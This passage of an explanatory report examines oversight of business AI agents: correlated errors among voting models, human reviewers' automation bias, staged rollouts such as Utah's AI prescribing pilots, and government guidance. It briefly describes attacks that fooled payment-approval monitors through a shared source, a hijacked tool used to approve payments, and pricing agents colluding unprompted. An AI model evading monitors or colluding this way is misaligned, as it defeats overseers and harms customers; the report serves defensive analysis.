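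| Voters | Correlation | Five votes | Thirteen votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 0.12% | 0.0001% |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Same model, more random variation | 0.18 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Same model | 0.42 | 2.2% | 2.1% |

Using different models clearly helps, but the upper limit on the error rate for thirteen votes from different families is still more than a thousand times the 3.4 errors per million that the paper reports. The paper also says that its system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This seems to be an algebra mistake, because solving its formula for thirteen voters gives a maximum of about 0.00005. The true error rate could be lower than the upper limit, but the formula doesn't support the claim that the system is robust to shared errors.

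The system starts with five voters and adds up to eight more when they disagree. The extra voters were needed in about 11% of cases and added 18% to the cost. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't fix an error every agent shares, because voters who make the same mistake agree and the system adds no more. The experiments used older small models, including GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may have lower error rates, but they could still read the same outdated record.

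The same problem affects a single reviewer model. If two checks each miss 10% of errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second check relies on the same data and misses 80% of the errors the first one missed, 8% get through. The company should therefore measure how often the second check catches errors the first one missed, because this is more useful to know than the second check's overall accuracy.

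Counting the independent sources behind an approval, instead of the votes for it, can help. Wang and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every attack that reliably fooled the monitors used a source they shared. A rule that counted independent sources was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, but blocked 0.9% of correct payments instead of 7.4%. For the contract agent, one model that reads both the supplier database and the insolvency register is probably a better check than five that read only the database.

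### Rule-based checks and fresh checks

Wang and colleagues also estimated which controls could have caught the errors in their 95 failed runs. Several controls could apply to the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs it might have caught |
|---|---|
| Separate judge that reads evidence the agent didn't use | 74% |
| Written goal, limits and success criteria, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Fresh check of the agent's beliefs against the real environment | 43% |
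| Rule that stops a run when it makes no progress | 40% |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Rules that check each action | 32% |

These figures are Claude's judgements from reading the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. In 92 of the runs, the agents took no action on any shared or outside system, so the low figure for action rules is weak evidence about how well spending caps work. The high figure for a separate judge is plausible because most of the runs contained evidence that the agents hadn't used. But the judge has to read that evidence, because a judge that sees only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistakes.

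Rule-based checks, such as those that enforce the operating envelope, need few resources to run and are easy to test, but they are only as reliable as the data they use.

A fresh check means consulting the source again before an important action. Before paying a deposit, for example, the harness could search the insolvency register again instead of relying on what the agent read last week. This can catch a change made during the task, but only if the source is up to date. Li found that when agents checked before retrying, they repeated an action in 0.8% of cases if the record updated immediately and in 13.4% if it updated with a delay.

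Model-based checks can look for problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but they need more computing power. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's new monitoring was expected to use about 20% as much computing power as the models it watches. Much of a contract agent's work doesn't justify that extra computing. The company could use rules for every action, fresh checks for payments and signatures, and a separate model to check the few decisions where a mistake would be very expensive.

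### Narrow agents and flexible agents

Many practitioners reduce risk by giving agents less freedom. In most of the case studies by Pan and colleagues, people had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. A scripted contract agent might check the delivery record, search the insolvency register, compare the price and draft a renewal, always in that order. It has fewer ways to go wrong, its owner can test each step, and it can't skip the insolvency search. CEO-Bench gives this approach some support because fixed rules beat every agent, although the researchers had tuned the rules to the same market.

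The objection is that companies buy agents because ordinary software can't handle unexpected situations. If the only supplier of a casting fails, a script can stop and alert a buyer, but it can't search for other foundries, notice that one uses a different alloy, or ask the engineers whether that matters. The best agents can now do some of this. In the AGNI experiments, GPT-5.5 usually got around obstacles that would have stopped a script.

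Both sides have a point, but a company can set different limits for different parts of the job. An agent benefits most from flexibility when searching and drafting, where mistakes are usually easy to correct, and needs much less when signing and paying, where mistakes are expensive. The contract agent could therefore investigate a supplier failure however it likes, while the harness allows it to commit money only through a fixed procedure. This would be slower, since the agent couldn't secure the last available castings overnight without waking someone. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much a day of stopped production costs compared with a deposit paid to the wrong foundry.

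## Human review, staged rollout and official guidance

If a buyer has to approve every deposit, a payment goes to the wrong foundry only when the agent makes a mistake and the buyer misses it. But most requests are correct, and after a few hundred it's tempting to click "approve" without reading. The safety that approval adds depends on how often people catch the agent's mistakes.

### How well people catch mistakes

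The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to supervise it and step in when something unusual happens. But supervisors slowly lose the skill they need to step in, because they rarely use it. Bainbridge also pointed out that even a motivated person can watch closely for rare events for only about half an hour.

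A buyer who has spent two years approving renewals negotiated by the contract agent hasn't negotiated any in that time. If the supplier then becomes insolvent, that may be the first case that needs the buyer's own judgement.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that doctors' own skills may decline after they start using AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so part of the drop may have another cause.

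People also tend to trust a system too much, particularly after it has worked well for a while, a tendency called automation bias. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested it on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The trial was small, and diagnosing a patient is different from approving a payment, but the result suggests that training alone doesn't remove the bias.

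Automation bias can cancel part of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent is wrong on 10% of cases and reviewers catch 80% of its mistakes, so 2% of cases end badly. A new model cuts the agent's error rate to 1%, but the reviewers relax and now catch only 30% of its mistakes. Then 0.7% of cases end badly, which is about a third of the earlier rate even though the agent makes a tenth as many mistakes.

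IMDA advises companies to identify the core skills of each job and give staff enough practice to keep them. The company could, for instance, have its buyers negotiate one renewal in twenty without the agent. This takes time, but it means somebody can do the work if the agent is unavailable.

### Checking the reviewers

The May 2026 version of IMDA's framework suggests tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. If they rarely reject or change anything, or respond very quickly, they may be approving actions without checking them.

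The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If buyers reject 2% of requests, the agent may be wrong 2% of the time and the buyers may catch everything. Or the agent may be wrong 10% of the time and the buyers may catch a fifth. If buyers rarely reject correct requests, then

agent's error rate ≈ override rate / share of errors that reviewers catch

The company can measure the catch rate by adding deliberately wrong requests to the queue and setting the harness to block any that a buyer approves. Airports similarly add images of weapons to the X-rays that baggage screeners see. The test requests have to resemble real mistakes, because a buyer who spots a $9 million payment to an unknown firm may still approve an ordinary deposit to an insolvent one.

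Response times are easier to interpret. If the agent sends 240 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes eight hours. A buyer who finishes in one hour spends an average of 15 seconds on each, which isn't long enough to read a contract.

The design of approval requests also matters. IMDA describes CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without permission but needs approval to edit them, and that approval expires at the end of the session. Approval to run a command is permanent for that project or command, which spares users repeated requests but lets one hasty decision cover every later use. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a later command looks suspicious, even when the user has approved similar ones.

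It also explains complicated commands in plain language. This probably helps, but the explanation can repeat the agent's mistakes. A request to pay a deposit, for example, should therefore also show the buyer the entry in the insolvency register.

### Approval, later review and live monitoring

A person can approve an action beforehand, review it afterwards, or watch the agent work and step in when necessary.

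| Form of oversight | Example | When it can prevent the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A buyer signs off each deposit | If the buyer notices the mistake |
| Later review | A buyer checks a sample of renewals every Friday | If the company can still reverse the action |
| Live monitoring | A buyer watches a negotiation and can take over | If the agent works slowly enough to follow |

Approval is the best of these for rare, severe errors, but only if it covers few actions. Suppose the contract agent takes 5,000 actions a month, and one of them would cost the company $1 million. A buyer with 1,000 minutes for review could check every action for 12 seconds. If only 50 of the actions, such as deposits and termination letters, could do that much damage, the buyer could instead spend 20 minutes on each of those. A random 10% sample would miss the million-dollar action nine times out of ten, and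 when the sample did include it, the review would usually come too late.

Somebody has to choose the 50 actions. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance published in May 2026 by cybersecurity agencies from five countries, says this choice belongs to the people who design or operate the system, not the agent. This is sensible because an agent that has misjudged an insolvent supplier as healthy would have no reason to ask for review. However, a mistaken action that isn't on the list will not be reviewed.

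Live monitoring is most effective when the work is slow and mistakes are visible. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

A company can use different forms of oversight for different tasks. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step:

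| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. It also treats every request in the first group as fully reversible, which seems too generous for access requests. If the agent gives the wrong person access to the payroll, that person may see the salaries before the access is removed.

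### The Utah prescribing pilots

In a staged rollout, a company or regulator expands an agent's authority in steps, each of which depends on measured results. Utah began one in October 2026, when it let an AI system from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit.

The system reads a patient's health information and photographs and recommends a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the system handles only mild to moderate acne and sends any non-topical treatment to Nolla's clinicians. Patients check in every week, and those who don't improve also go to a clinician.

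In Utah's first pilot of AI-issued initial prescriptions, supervision loosens in three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). KSL instead reports that the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients.

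Reviewing prescriptions after they are issued works fairly well for acne cream, because a doctor who spots a mistake the next day can call the patient before most of the tube is used. Reviewing the contract agent's deposits after they are made would be a poor choice.

In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic lets AI renew existing prescriptions. How strict the review is depends on whether its stages count all patients together or renewals in each class of drug, and published accounts differ on this. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class, followed by random checks of about 10%. The second version is much stricter for uncommon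 drugs. If a class accounts for 1% of renewals, the first 250 patients would include only two or three people taking it.

### What 100 or 500 clean cases establish

If the physicians find no mistakes in 100 cases, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence. For 500 cases, the limit is about 0.6%. Both figures assume that the physicians catch every mistake. If they catch only half, the limits double to about 6% and 1.2%.

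Neither number is strong evidence about rare harm. If one patient in 5,000 would have a serious reaction that a doctor would have prevented, the chance of at least one such case is 2% in the first 100 patients and 10% in the first 500. The pilot would therefore reach its third stage without a serious case about nine times out of ten.

The first 500 patients may also include too few unusual cases to show how often the agent gets them wrong. If one patient in 50 has a condition that looks like acne but isn't, only about ten of the 500 would have it, and ten correct decisions would still be consistent with an error rate as high as 26% for such patients.

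Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. 10,000 cases without an error would be much stronger evidence than the pilot's first 500, but KSL doesn't report how many the system got right. Test cases may also include fewer blurry photographs and forgotten allergies than real ones.

The weekly sample in the third stage is better at detecting common problems. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, an update raises its error rate to 2%, and a doctor checks 20 a week. Each week's sample would have a 33% chance of containing a mistake, so the first would turn up after about three weeks on average. By then, about 60 patients would have had the wrong prescription. Checking 100 a week would raise the chance to 87%.

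The state also gets monthly reports from Nolla, which include the number of patients and any outcomes the company has observed. Like companies' own incident records, these reports leave out anything that nobody noticed.

Critics object to the design's shift toward less human review. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) told the state in May that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls the state's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook". The objection is strongest for the third stage, since 500 clean cases can't rule out rare harm. It is weaker for routine mistakes, because a doctor who approves thousands of correct acne prescriptions is likely to stop reading them closely.

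Doctors' representatives also objected to the Doctronic pilot. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained about how late it had learned of the agreement and recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. In October the state approved three more health pilots, which could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). The head of the state's AI office said that this time board members helped develop the Nolla pilot.

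An organization can also widen a rollout by adding users and tools instead of raising the number of cases. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, first gave AI programming agents only to its own staff, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. It used this phase to build central logging and test its safeguards, and is now extending the agents to other agencies. IMDA's account gives no error rate that GovTech had to meet before moving on. A company that copies this approach should set one, or the next phase may start just because nobody has complained.

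### When to reduce an agent's authority again

A rollout plan also needs a way to reverse an expansion of an agent's scope. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce that scope, and rules that automatically restrict the agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. It doesn't give thresholds, so each organisation has to choose its own.

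One possible rule is to return to human approval of every action if reviewers find two or more mistakes in the last 100 decisions they checked. If the agent's true error rate is 0.5%, each sample of 100 has a 9% chance of causing a false alarm. If the rate has risen to 4%, there is a 91% chance of catching the increase. A stricter rule would catch more problems but cause more false alarms, which is reasonable when staff are available to approve every action.

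One severe mistake should be enough for a company to restrict an agent. If the contract agent pays an insolvent supplier, the company should withdraw the agent's power to pay deposits and find the cause, without waiting for a second case to make the result statistically convincing. It should leave unrelated tasks unchanged.

Authority should also shrink when the agent changes. IMDA advises a lighter review for small changes, such as rewording a prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. This can conflict with a rollout that requires a set number of cases before the agent advances. An agent that handles 200 cases a month takes two and a half months to reach 500, so if the developer replaces the model every two months, no version reaches that number. The company can keep an older model running, replay past cases on the new one, or accept that the agent will stay at the second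 stage.

To be able to return to an earlier stage of the rollout, a company needs to keep enough trained staff to do the work at that stage. A purchasing department that has shrunk from ten buyers to two can't suddenly review every contract.

### What official guidance recommends

The US agencies CISA and NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK are mostly cautious in their joint guidance on agents. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never give them broad access, and start small. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice in August.

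Taken literally, this rules out a contract agent that can sign and pay. But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and for "high stakes actions" it also recommends agreement among several agents. Those controls would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The restriction to low-risk work is easier to apply as a default, with exceptions only for specific actions and with approval in place.

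One of its invented scenarios resembles the contract agent. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action came from a trusted agent, so a reviewer who reads only the logs would probably miss the attack.

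Singapore's IMDA accepts in its framework that people can't continuously watch every agent at scale, and asks for human approval at important points, such as irreversible actions or unusual behaviour. It also says the system should refuse an action if the human supervisor can't be reached, although this could hold up urgent orders.

IMDA's framework also covers problems that arise between agents. A customer-service agent may offer refunds to close complaints quickly, while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. Pricing agents at competing firms may monitor each other and settle on higher prices without being told to collude. A person who reviews each agent's actions separately may find nothing wrong with any of them, so someone also has to review the combined result.

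Neither document contains evidence that its recommendations reduce losses. IMDA's case studies come from the organisations involved, and most describe what those organisations did without measuring how well it worked. The advice is still useful as a checklist, particularly where it matches the evidence from incidents. For example, IMDA recommends enforcing approval through the system rather than through the prompt, which would have protected Summer Yue's inbox.

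### Legal duties and accountability

Most of this guidance isn't law. The five-country document says it isn't legal advice, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* says Singapore's framework is voluntary. Organisations there are still legally accountable for what their agents do.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Renewing a contract for castings isn't on the high-risk list. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let them override or stop it, and help them stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing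 them by up to 16 months for uses such as job screening and credit assessment, so a company needs to check which date applies.

Financial firms in the EU have further duties under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. The Act makes a firm's management responsible for its technology risks and requires the firm to report major incidents. The firm stays fully responsible when an outside supplier provides the technology, so a bank can't shift responsibility to the developer of its agent's model.

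Utah's pilots work differently because the state temporarily relaxes existing rules. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office needs the agreement of the industry's regulator. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months to run its system and says that this isn't an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still seek a remedy from Nolla under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

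Accountability within a company is easiest to establish when one person owns each use of an agent. At the consulting firm PwC Singapore, the owner of a report-writing system is accountable for its responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, developers maintain the system, and the people who use the reports check them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency asks government agencies to make accountability for an agent's actions traceable, with records that others can audit.

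The contract agent's owner might be the head of purchasing. It would be unfair to hold only the buyer who approved the deposit responsible, particularly if the company gave that buyer 240 requests a day. Whoever set that workload would share the responsibility, because it left the buyer too little time to read most of the requests.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Some researchers think companies shouldn't build the most autonomous agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond constraints set in advance. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. They also say the balance of risks and benefits depends on the task and on what the people involved do.

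Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy is narrower than it sounds. A contract agent that signs and pays without approval is at level 5, the highest on Feng and colleagues' scale, but it doesn't meet the definition if it can use only a fixed set of tools. Mitchell and colleagues give a good reason to keep limits that the agent can't change, but their argument doesn't show whether a buyer should approve each deposit within those limits.

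Whether more control reduces risk also depends on how well people use it. An inattentive reviewer adds delay but little safety, and sometimes rejects a correct decision.

Delay can do harm too. The Utah Office of AI Policy defends its pilots partly by pointing to shortages of health workers in most of the state's counties. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz puts the avoidable cost of patients not taking their medication at more than $100 billion a year. His company sells a service meant to reduce that cost, and the figure covers people who miss their medication for any reason, so faster renewals could save only part of it. Still, requiring a doctor can leave a patient without blood-pressure tablets while they wait for an appointment. Physician groups have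 warned that prescribing without a doctor's oversight puts patients at risk (Fortune, 2026).

An example with invented figures shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 10,000 patients want treatment. If a doctor has to approve each prescription, 5% give up waiting, at a cost of $200 each, or $100,000 in total. Without the doctor, an extra 1% get the wrong treatment, at $500 each, or $50,000. On these figures, removing the doctor saves $50,000. But if one patient in 5,000 also suffers a serious harm that the doctor would have prevented, at $100,000 each, those two cases add $200,000 to the cost of removing the doctor, and keeping the doctor saves $150,000.

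The decision therefore depends on the rate of serious harm, and a pilot with 500 clean cases can't distinguish a rate of one in 5,000 from zero. A small pilot would take years to collect enough cases. A regulator can limit the harm from a wrong decision by starting with treatments that rarely cause serious harm, so acne cream is a good place to begin. But a good year with acne cream would provide little evidence about riskier drugs, so it would be a weak reason to move on to them.
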